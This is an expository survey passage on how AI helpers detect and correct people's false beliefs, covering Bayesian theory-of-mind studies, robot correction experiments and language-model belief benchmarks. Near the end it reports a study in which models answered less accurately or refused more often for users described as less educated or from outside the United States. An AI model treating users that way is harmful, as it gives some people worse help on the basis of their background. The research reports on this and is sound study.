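Another possible mistake is to count being told something as knowing it. *Ask Good Questions for Large Language Models* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes an assistant that estimates how well the user knows each concept. After each reply, it lists the concepts covered and updates its estimates as if the user had correctly answered a question on each. With the numbers in the table above, an assistant that did this would stop explaining a rule after mentioning it twice, even if the tenant had skimmed both messages. It would be safer to treat an explanation as weaker evidence than a correct answer, and to wait to see whether the person uses what was explained.

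### Asking people what they know

People are often poor judges of their own knowledge, so a helper who simply asks them what they know may get a wrong answer. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) found this in a study of 515 conversations with an AI shopping assistant. Each participant rated themselves a novice, an intermediate or an expert on a type of product, such as cameras or bicycles. They then took a test of 30 factual statements and used the assistant to find a hidden product that matched a short story about someone's needs.

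Kostric and colleagues found that self-ratings were only weakly related to test scores, and that many people who called themselves intermediates or experts did badly on the test. Self-rated novices found the right product 44.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for self-rated experts. When people were grouped by test score instead, experts did better than novices, by 40.4% to 35.9%. The researchers conclude that self-ratings mislead. The weak link with test scores is stronger evidence for this than the success rates are. The test-based groups had only about 100 people each, so chance could easily explain the 4.5-point gap between them, and it could plausibly explain the 8-point gap between the self-rated groups too.

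A helper could also use the test to tell missing knowledge from a false belief. For each statement, people chose between "definitely true", "probably true", "I don't know", "probably false" and "definitely false". Someone who picks "I don't know" lacks the fact, while someone who picks "definitely false" for a true statement has a firm false belief. But the test has 30 questions, and few people who just want to buy a camera would answer them all first.

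Kostric and colleagues therefore tried to infer people's level from the conversations alone. Experts named more technical features than novices (9.0 versus 6.8 per conversation) and wrote slightly longer messages. These differences are small, and a talkative novice could easily look like an expert. Their best model sorted people into three groups correctly 52.4% of the time. They defined novices as the bottom fifth of scorers and experts as the top fifth, which leaves about 60% of people in the middle. If the test conversations had the same mix, always answering "intermediate" would have done better. The language models they prompted, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 21% and 49%.

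A question about one fact should work better than a general rating, but it still takes time and people can answer it incorrectly. Suppose 40% of people know a fact that is worth 10 to the rest. The table shows the average benefit per person after subtracting the burden of the explanation but not of the question. In the rows with a yes-or-no question, the helper assumes the answer is correct. The test question has the same guess and slip rates as the practice cases, and nobody learns from answering it.

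| What the helper does | Explanation costs 1 | Explanation costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains to everyone | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Asks "Do you know this?" and everyone answers correctly | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Asks, but one in five people who lack the fact say they know it | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Sets one test question | 5.0 | 2.7 |

When the explanation is short, even a perfectly accurate answer adds only 0.4, and a few overconfident people turn that gain into a loss. The test question adds nothing, because the helper should explain the fact whether the person gets it right or wrong. When the explanation is long, every kind of question helps, as long as it takes little time. The yes-or-no question is slightly better than the test question here, but the two become equal if about one in four people who lack the fact say they know it.

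Asking whether someone knows about an option also tells them that it exists. "Did you know that the city can inspect your flat?" informs a tenant who didn't know and takes only a couple of seconds for one who did. The helper can then explain how inspections work only to tenants who answer no. The question is less useful for a tenant who knows about inspections but wrongly thinks that complaining leads to eviction, since they can truthfully answer yes. "What would happen if you complained to the city?" takes longer to answer, but it gives that tenant a chance to mention the false belief.

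## How can a helper tell that someone is mistaken?

People show what they believe by what they do as well as by what they say. A tenant who compares prices for new boilers probably thinks they have to pay for one. A helper can assume that the tenant is acting sensibly given their beliefs and goals, then work out which beliefs and goals would make the behaviour sensible. Psychologists call this *Bayesian theory of mind*. It can identify a particular false belief, which a mastery estimate can't, but a helper who uses it can also mistake an unusual goal for an error.

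### Reasoning backwards from an action

Suppose a helper sees someone walking to a bus stop on a day when the bus is cancelled. Beforehand, the helper thought there was a 0.3 chance that this person didn't know. Someone who doesn't know has a 0.8 chance of walking to the stop. Someone who knows has a 0.1 chance, since they might be meeting a friend there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person is mistaken:

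0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77.

If the person had gone anywhere else, the probability would have fallen from 30% to 9%.

An action is stronger evidence of a mistake when someone who knew the facts would be less likely to take it. If there were a popular café beside the stop, and 40% of the people who knew about the cancellation walked that way, the same walk would raise the probability that the person is mistaken to only 46%.

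### The food-truck experiments

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason about others in this way. In its animations, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

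People who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

The researchers built a model that does the same. For each combination of beliefs and desires that the student might have, it calculates

Pr(action | new beliefs, desires) × Pr(new beliefs | what he sees, old beliefs) × Pr(what he sees | situation) × Pr(old beliefs, desires, situation).

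From right to left, these terms represent how likely the combination was to begin with, what the student would see from where he stands, how that would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to walk the way he did. The modelled student is Boltzmann-rational, so he usually but not always takes the best route.

In one experiment, 16 people watched the animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far spot. In another, 176 people saw the path someone took through a building and had to work out from it where three food carts were. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

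| Model | What the student wanted | What he believed | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only his direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that leaves out false beliefs also infers the student's goals less accurately. A helper that assumes everyone knows the facts will misread people's goals as well as their beliefs. The direction-of-movement model matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but the researchers had to fit it separately to each experiment.

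These results show that the model agrees with human observers, but not that either is right about real people. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there were no actual beliefs to check the answers against. The researchers also left out five animations in which no belief or goal would make his path sensible, but a helper can't leave out people who behave strangely. Baker and colleagues suggest that we may expect others to be more rational than they really are.

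### A mistake, an unusual goal or a slip?

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student called Harold who walks to the library on a Sunday, when it is closed. He may wrongly believe that it is open, or he may be almost sure that it is closed but need a book badly enough to try anyway. He may also be returning a book to the night drop box, in which case he has made no mistake.

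People can also act oddly by accident. Suppose that 7% of the people who know the bus is cancelled walk to the stop to meet a friend, and 3% forget and walk there out of habit. The table divides up the 0.77 example accordingly, then shows the effect of one more observation. Someone waiting for a bus has an 80% chance of watching the road and a 5% chance of waving to somebody at the stop. For someone meeting a friend, the chances are 10% and 80%.

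| Explanation | After the walk | If they then watch the road | If they then wave to somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never knew about the cancellation | 77% | 90% | 23% |
| Meeting a friend | 16% | 2% | 75% |
| Forgot about it | 7% | 8% | 2% |

One more observation is enough to distinguish a person with a false belief from one with another goal, but it doesn't help distinguish someone who never knew from someone who forgot. Both behave the same way at the stop, so the first explanation remains about 11 times as likely as the second in every column, however long the helper watches them wait.

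At the bus stop this doesn't matter, since the same reminder helps both. It does matter when someone deletes a file they needed. If they thought the "delete" button only hid the file, they need an explanation. If their finger slipped, they already know what the button does and need a way to undo the deletion.

Context can help when behaviour doesn't show whether someone is mistaken. If Harold arrives carrying a library book that is due tomorrow, he may have come to use the drop box. He is less likely to think the library is open if he arrives at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday.

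People's goals are usually easier to infer than their beliefs. Baker and colleagues (2011) point out that someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it. A helper should therefore be less confident about what someone believes than about what they want, and asking is often quicker than watching for more clues. The helper could ask, "Are you waiting for the bus?" It takes hardly longer to say, "If you're waiting for the bus, it's cancelled today", which informs the person if they need it and lets someone who is meeting a friend ignore it.

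### When the person was right

A needless correction can do very little harm. Suppose Harold is going to the library to leave a book in the drop box. If somebody tells him that the library is closed, he can say that he knows and return his book. He loses more if the helper acts on its guess instead of speaking. If a navigation app treats his trip as a mistake and sends him home, he never reaches the drop box.

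The helper may also be the one with the false belief. Suppose the helper's information about cancellations is wrong one time in ten. When the bus is running, 80% of people walk to the stop. When it isn't, the figures above imply that 31% do. Seeing one person walk there should raise the helper's estimate that the bus is running after all from 10% to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.31) = 0.22.

If three people walk there independently, the estimate rises to 66%, and the helper should check its information before correcting anyone. The evidence would be weaker if all three had relied on the same old timetable.

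People make this kind of inference easily. In the experiment with hidden food carts, they worked out facts about the world from the behaviour of someone who could see more than they could. A helper that treats every surprising action as a mistake ignores evidence that the person may know something it doesn't. It may also talk people out of good plans, which leaves them with less effective control than if it had said nothing.

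### Assistants for people with the wrong picture

People can also be wrong about how a device works. Someone flying a simulated spacecraft may expect it to stop when they release the thruster, but it keeps drifting. Their key presses then look clumsy, although they would have worked if the craft had behaved as they expected.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built an assistant on this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. It watches a person do tasks with known goals and finds the beliefs about how the device works that would make the person's actions close to optimal. When the goal is unknown, it uses those beliefs to estimate what the person expects each key press to do, then takes the action that actually has that effect.

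Twelve people tried the assistant in a spacecraft-landing game. According to Reddy's later thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), they landed more often and crashed less often with its help. The belief that best explained their actions was that the game ran more slowly than it really did.

The researchers had the same difficulty separating beliefs from goals. If the assistant sees a person pursue only one goal, it can explain everything they do by assuming they expect any key to take them there. To rule this out, the researchers used several tasks with different goals, and in some tests also assumed that the person's beliefs were not too far from the truth. Their method can in principle work without knowing the goals, but they found that this usually made the person's beliefs too hard to infer. An assistant talking to a stranger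 seldom knows the person's goal in advance.

This assistant never tells the player that the game is faster than they think. It gives them more effective control while it is switched on, but it isn't designed to help them fly without it.

Reddy also describes assistants that change what people believe by choosing what to show them. In another version of the landing game, the assistant learned how a player misjudged the craft's tilt and exaggerated the tilt on the display to compensate, which helped players keep the craft more level. A distorted display can give someone a more accurate belief, but it could mislead a player who learned to read the tilt correctly.

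Another of these assistants is meant to guide a blind person indoors by naming one nearby object at a time, because a full list might overwhelm them. It names the object that reveals the most about the person's location, such as a landmark visible from only one place. In tests with simulated users, this worked much better than naming visible objects at random.

### Reminders and instructions

Some false beliefs come from forgetting. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates people who look at an object in one room, then have to remember it to choose the correct end of a corridor. At each step, the simulated person has a fixed chance of losing each memory of the object. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the correct end. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they spend longer looking. At 70%, they sometimes turn back to check, and at 100% they guess without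 looking.

An assistant can use these patterns to estimate how forgetful someone is. In the simulations, its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. At first it had trouble telling a forgetting rate of 40% from one of 60%, because the two can lead to similar actions.

The assistant could then stay silent, take a small penalty to remind the person what they had seen, or take a larger one to tell them which way to go. It learned to mostly leave people with good memories alone. It gave moderately forgetful people more reminders and instructions, often just before they had to choose. It gave people with the worst memories mainly instructions, since they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

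The penalties represent the attention that messages take, but the researchers chose them and did not measure how much an interruption disrupts a real person. Still, giving reminders a smaller penalty than instructions is good for people's control. A reminder about the object gives someone a fact they can use for other purposes, which an instruction to turn right does not.

Zhu and colleagues tested the assistant only on simulated people, who forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed and always believed its reminders.

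### Finding the smallest useful correction

Once a helper knows which beliefs are wrong, it has to decide which ones to correct. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, consider an AI system whose plan makes no sense to a person because the person has a different picture of the task. They propose that the system suggest changes to the person's picture until the plan looks like the best one, rather than explain its reasoning from its own point of view, which they call a soliloquy. In this approach, called *model reconciliation*, the system usually looks for the smallest set of changes that works.

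Suppose someone wants the fastest way across town. The helper suggests the tram, which surprises them because of what they believe about journey times:

| Route | What the person believes | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 20 minutes | Cancelled |
| Tram | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Walking | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |

If the traveller hears both that the bus is cancelled and how long the tram really takes, the tram becomes the best choice by their own reckoning. If they heard only about the cancellation, they would walk, and if they heard only the true tram time, the bus would still look faster. The helper can leave out the true walking time.

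The helper could also tell them about the bus and the walking time and leave out the tram. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several smallest explanations, which people value differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Someone who hears the true tram time can use it again tomorrow. Someone who hears the walking time instead takes the same tram today, but still thinks it takes 35 minutes and may leave home too early next time.

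Model reconciliation therefore saves attention but isn't designed for effective control. It corrects only the beliefs that keep the person from accepting one plan, and can leave false beliefs that matter for other goals. A helper who wanted to give the person more control would state all three facts here, since the third takes only a few seconds. The method also assumes what the person's goal is. If they wanted the exercise, they would still walk after hearing every fact in the table, and a helper who kept correcting them would waste their time.

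*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) defines explanations so that they can add only information from the robot's own model. This stops the robot from inventing a convenient falsehood, but if the robot is wrong about the tram, it will pass on the error.

The helper also has to know what the person believes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that the original method assumes this knowledge, and describes a 2018 extension that finds an explanation to suit several possible sets of beliefs. For example, a helper who isn't sure whether the traveller has heard about the bus would mention it anyway, so some people will hear things they already know. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests that the system can approximate a person's beliefs from past interactions,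 but a new user may not have any.

### Do people accept a robot's corrections?

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) adapted the food-truck model for a simulated robot that tidies a room. In an online study, 110 people saw where a ball and a teddy bear were. Fog then covered the room and hid the fact that the toys had changed places, and the robot asked which toy to fetch first. One version of the robot told people about the swap and asked what they wanted to do. Another told them but didn't ask. A third followed the original instruction without mentioning the swap, and a fourth ignored both the instruction and the false belief.

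People rated the two robots that mentioned the swap as more transparent than the two that didn't, meaning that they found the robots' behaviour easier to understand and predict, and closer to what they expected. They also said that these robots helped them more to understand what had changed. The researchers had predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most, but the results did not confirm this. Trust differed significantly only between the robot that mentioned the swap without asking and the one that ignored everything.

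The study gives little evidence on whether a robot needs to infer beliefs to help, because a robot that announced every swap to everyone, with no model of what they thought, would have said much the same thing. In one example from the study, someone hears about the swap and still tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it. The model infers that this person still holds the false belief, but someone who didn't mind which toy came first would have given the same instruction.

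Much the same team then ran an in-person study with 98 people, reported in *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched an experimenter put three coloured balls into boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The participants came back and asked a humanoid robot called Pepper to point out the balls in a certain order. Pepper explained to 50 of them that they were wrong about where a ball was, and went along with the mistake for the other 48.

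Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction, although it was true. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot, how warm or competent they found it, or how well they thought it had taken their beliefs into account. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference. The 8 who accepted the correction rated the robot as more morally trustworthy than the 42 who rejected it did, but they may have accepted it because they already trusted the robot.

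It was easier for Pepper to detect the false belief than to persuade participants that they were mistaken, because its model started with what each participant had seen. Some participants said they were suspicious when the robot contradicted them, and others trusted the experimenter more. Several said that Pepper should have explained what might have happened to the balls.

Their doubts may have been reasonable, because people also use Bayes' rule, at least roughly, to judge their helpers. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has moved a ball. They expect the robot to report it whenever the ball has been moved, but also to report it by mistake in 10% of the cases where the ball hasn't been moved. When the robot says that the ball has been moved, they should still think there is only a 34% chance that this is true.

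The researchers suggest that Pepper could have said it saw the experimenter swap the red and green balls during the questionnaire. A faulty robot would be much less likely to say something so specific. If the participant thought the robot would say this by mistake only 1% of the time, the same calculation would give an 84% chance that the robot was right.

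## Can language models keep track of what people believe?

In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues had to list the possible beliefs and goals before their model could infer anything. A language model can reply to "I'm saving up for a new boiler because the lease says I have to" without such a list. But to help, it has to distinguish what the tenant believes from what the law says, and consider both when choosing its reply.

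### The false-belief test

Since 1983, psychologists have tested whether children can keep track of what other people believe, using stories like this one. Ana puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to a coat pocket. The psychologist then asks the child where Ana will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because Ana didn't see Ben move the keys, but young children often say the coat pocket.

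If a language model answers "the drawer", its answer fits Ana's belief rather than the facts, but we don't know how it got there. Models are trained on text that contains many such stories, and the rule "name the first place" gives the right answer in them even though it ignores Ana. Researchers can check for this by changing a detail. If Ana watches Ben through a window, she will look in the pocket, but a model that follows the rule will still output "the drawer".

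Early results were mixed. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports Kosinski's finding that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ullman's reply. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made small changes to such tasks, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 failed many of the altered versions. Kosinski later tested GPT-4 on forty newly written tasks, and it did about as well as six-year-olds.

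Newer models rarely fail the standard false-belief test. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a person was to look for an object in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the container where the person believed the object was and 0% to the one that held it. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely others are to look there, but GPT-5 showed no such bias. The older GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers.

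Even so, a model can answer a question about a story correctly and still be wrong about other beliefs in it. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list everything each character believed. In the story about the keys, a model might correctly say that Ana will look in the drawer but wrongly add that Ana thinks Ben knows the keys are in his coat. Some models answered every question about a story correctly, yet listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was away.

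The best model on this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 81% of ordinary questions about the stories but scored only 62 out of 100 for its lists of beliefs. That score probably understates its ability, because another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 73 against lists written by people.

### Naming a belief and using it

An assistant also has to work out what a person will do because of a belief. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary takes it to the checkout. The models had to say whether Mary knew about the mould, whether she would pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she had paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question had two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

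| Model | Says what the person knows | Predicts what they do | Judges what they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always said correctly that the person didn't know, but more than a third of the time it then predicted that they would act as if they did. An assistant that made this mistake might predict that the tenant would refuse to pay for the boiler, and so fail to warn them.

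The scores for judging are harder to interpret. A model that guessed would score 50%, so GPT-4o's score of 15% means that it usually chose the wrong answer rather than guessing. It may have judged Mary by facts she didn't know. But some models may also have taken "Was that reasonable?" to be asking whether it's a good idea to buy mouldy crisps.

Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knew helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then predicted behaviour correctly 96.9% of the time and judged it correctly 84.1% of the time, though GPT-4o's score for judging rose only to 42.2%. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, because they could reason at length without considering what the person knew. For example, in one story a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away from the snake.

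In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found a similar benefit from reminders in three smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time without a reminder and 63.2% with one. Showing it solved examples instead of a reminder raised its prediction score to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging from 26.2% to 14.0%.

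These scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Gu and colleagues gave the same Llama model the same questions and reported 54.6% for judging, about twice Saxena and colleagues' figure. The gap between naming a belief and using it appears in both studies, but its exact size for any one model means little. Neither study tested a model newer than GPT-5.

### Deciding whom to tell

Conversations are closer to an assistant's work than two-sentence stories are. In FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, people join and leave a group conversation, and a model has to work out who missed what. In ToMATO, from 2025, two language models talk while each writes down thoughts that the other can't see, and the model under test answers questions about those thoughts. But in FANToM the model only observes and answers questions, as *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so it never has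 to decide whether to speak.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a game around that decision. Players see objects go into containers but miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. The model is then told, for example, that its teammate will have to say what is in the bag. It can tell the teammate, ask somebody or do nothing. A right answer earns the team one point, and telling or asking loses it half a point. So telling is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise be more likely than not to answer wrong. This is the earlier rule for when to explain a fact, with half a point standing for the attention an explanation takes.

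Models that had to act without writing out any reasoning tended to inform the teammate whether or not the information was needed. Older models did no better than chance. Some newer ones correctly identified the teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time, but when they had to tell a false belief from a true one and act on it, they chose correctly only 64.3% of the time. When models could reason first, the best recent ones were almost perfect, and they improved mainly by no longer telling people things they already knew.

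The same game tested whether a model could recognise that its own information might be out of date because it had left the room. Without written reasoning, every model performed at about chance, but with it, some recent models matched the ten people who played. This ability matters for assistants too, since a model that learned a city's inspection rules a year ago may have missed a change.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a pilot and the other a baker, and the words are "runway", "oven", "meal" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "meal" is the natural choice because it suits both jobs. If only the pilot knows the other's job, both should pick "oven", because the baker has no reason to think of aeroplanes. If neither knows, they should pick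 "house", which has nothing to do with either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. It struggled in the third unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models, which were smaller, succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time when one player was uninformed, usually because the informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. There were only ten sets of words, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

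Juneja and colleagues set a harder task, in which several AI agents share a simulated house, each knows things that the others don't, and they can send only a few messages. On the hard version, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge. In one failure, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but said so only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

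This doesn't prove that models can't use what they know about others. The researchers generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that leading models had already failed, so low scores were to be expected. On the standard version, the gap was reversed, with Gemini Pro completing 39% of tasks but answering only 28% of the questions about knowledge.

These results suggest that the best models of early 2026 could usually track one person's knowledge in a short text if they had time to reason. They were less reliable when they answered immediately, when several people knew different things, or when nobody had prompted the models to consider what others knew. None of these studies tested the models released in autumn 2026, which may well do better.

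### "Do I believe that?"

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish what a person believes from what is true. They described the problem in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and published a larger study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), which tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some questions had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false.

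GPT-4o answered questions about a speaker's own beliefs correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better with false beliefs held by somebody else, as in "James believes that X". Newer models answered correctly 95% of the time in those cases, compared with 62.6% for the speaker's own false beliefs. For older models, the figures were 79% and 52.5%.

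News reports treated this as a serious flaw, and The Independent quotes a warning that confusing belief with knowledge can cause serious errors in law, medicine and journalism. Some coverage also misdescribed the test. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* says the models failed to correct false beliefs, but they actually lost marks for failing to acknowledge those beliefs, often because they disputed them instead.

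This may not be a failure. People rarely ask an assistant whether they believe what they have just said they believe. Someone who does may want to know whether the claim is true, so it is sensible for a model to check it. This could also explain why models did better with James, who isn't there to benefit from a correction.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found good evidence that the models were judging whether claims were true instead of answering the question they were asked. They gave ten open models the same kind of question with various verbs. The models answered correctly 25% of the time when their written reasoning checked whether a false claim was true, and 76% of the time when it didn't. The researchers then added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models acknowledged what the speaker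 had said about a false claim.

| What the speaker says | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One sentence in the instructions removed most of the errors after "I believe" and similar verbs, so the models were mostly able to do the task. Still, a model that replies "no" is wrongly telling the speaker that they don't hold the belief. The test allowed only "yes", "no" and "undeterminable", whereas in a conversation the model could acknowledge the belief and correct it by saying, "Yes, but the law says otherwise".

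The difference matters most when an assistant records what someone thinks. A doctor who asks for a summary of a conversation needs to read that the patient believes antibiotics cure colds, not that the patient believes the opposite. But forbidding fact-checking everywhere would be a bad solution. Nguyen and Salim warn that it could also suppress corrections people need.

Their results for different levels of confidence are more worrying for a helper. The five largest models acknowledged false beliefs at least 73% of the time when the speaker was up to 80% confident. Accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points when the speaker was 100% confident, and these speakers are also the least likely to ask whether they are wrong.

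### Keeping a separate record of beliefs

If a model mixes up facts and beliefs, a program can store them separately. A method called SymbolicToM keeps a record for each character and updates it only when that character could have noticed a change. In the story about the keys, Ben's record would change to "coat pocket" while Ana's stayed at "drawer". *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 77.0% of questions correctly on a set of such stories, and 98.6% with SymbolicToM.

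That method suits stories about moving objects. When Saxena and colleagues used a version of it with Llama 3.1 8B on two other benchmarks, accuracy rose by only about six percentage points, to 47.5% and 48.8%.

AutoToM is meant to work more widely. It pairs a language model with the Bayesian inference described in the previous section. The language model generates possibilities for what a person might believe or want and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. AutoToM then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. It also automatically selects which factors to include.

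In one example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them for a customer. AutoToM first considers only what she might have seen, and gives a 50% chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. It scores this attempt as

−H − α|M|,

where H is the remaining uncertainty, |M| is the number of mental factors in the model and α is a small penalty for each one. An even chance between two answers gives H = 0.693, and the penalty here is 0.04, so the score is −0.733. This is below the program's threshold of −0.693, so it adds Kavya's goal and her action. Somebody who wanted a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she knew were damaged. If that raised the chance to 90%, H would fall to about 0.33, which would easily justify another small penalty.

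Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The gain was largest on a benchmark with very long descriptions, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. On short everyday stories like Kavya's, it rose only from 82.4% to 86.9%. The method calls the language model several times per question, which takes time and money. It also sometimes includes irrelevant possibilities or wrongly estimates how likely similar ones are. Models that reason before answering may now get some of the same benefit without a separate program.

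When Ackerman replaced the story in the game with an accurate list of what each player knew and believed, models that answered at once improved from 64.3% to 97.4% at deciding whether a teammate's belief needed correcting. A model's own record may be less accurate. In the study by Bawatneh and colleagues, models were right only 56% to 75% of the time about whether a belief was private, shared with some characters or known to everyone. An assistant that relied on its own faulty record could repeat the same mistake throughout a conversation.

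A written record does have the advantage that the person can check it. An assistant could ask the tenant, "You seem to think you have to pay for the boiler. Is that right?" The tenant can then correct the assistant if it has misunderstood.

### What models infer about the user

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for beliefs inside the models in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studying mainly one open model, Qwen2.5-14B. They found that some of its components track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and that others, in later layers, retrieve the answer. The first group seems to track more than beliefs. An old photograph of the keys in the drawer is out of date in much the same way as Ana's belief, and the model may process the two similarly.

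Models also represent the person they are talking to. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and economic status from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model. Changing these internal signals changed the model's answers, so the model was using its guesses about the user. The researchers trained the classifiers largely on artificial conversations, which may reveal more about the user than real ones do.

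A guess about a user's education can help an assistant decide how much to explain, but it can also do harm. In another study from 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara placed short descriptions of the user before factual questions. The three models they tested tended to answer less accurately or refuse more often when the description suggested less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. The descriptions gave these traits directly, so the study doesn't show how often a model would infer them from someone's writing and then give worse answers.

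A tenant who makes spelling mistakes may need shorter sentences, but they need the same address for the housing inspectors as everyone else. Education is also a poor guide to what someone knows about a particular subject. Someone who left school at 16 may have been through three disputes with landlords, while a professor may never have heard of the inspectors.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the model's guesses beside the conversation and let users change them.

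## Do AI assistants correct users and fit answers to them?

An assistant can notice that a tenant is mistaken without telling them, correct a tenant who was right, or put the inspectors' address in an explanation the tenant can't follow. Researchers have tested for all three failures, mostly in models released between 2024 and early 2026.

### Mistakes that go unmentioned

The misinformation test in *HumanAgencyBench* uses 500 short paragraphs on well-established subjects, each with one false statement among true ones. For example, one paragraph describes cognitive behavioural therapy accurately, except for a claim that 95% of people treated for burnout recover in the long term. The simulated user sends the paragraph without asking anything, so the model has to decide to point out the error itself. Another model, o3, marks each reply out of 10. It takes off 10 points if the reply treats the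 false statement as true, 7 if the reply ignores it, and 3 if the reply corrects it without giving a reason.

The 25 models averaged 39.6%. A model that ignored every error would score 30%, so one that perfectly corrected about one error in seven and ignored the rest would reach that average. For every developer except xAI, the typical reply neither repeated the error nor mentioned it.

Some developers' newer models did much better:

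| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 26.2% | GPT-5 with reasoning (August 2025) | 85.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 28.2% | Claude 4.1 Opus (August 2025) | 79.2% |
| xAI | Grok 3 (February 2025) | 34.3% | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 66.8% |
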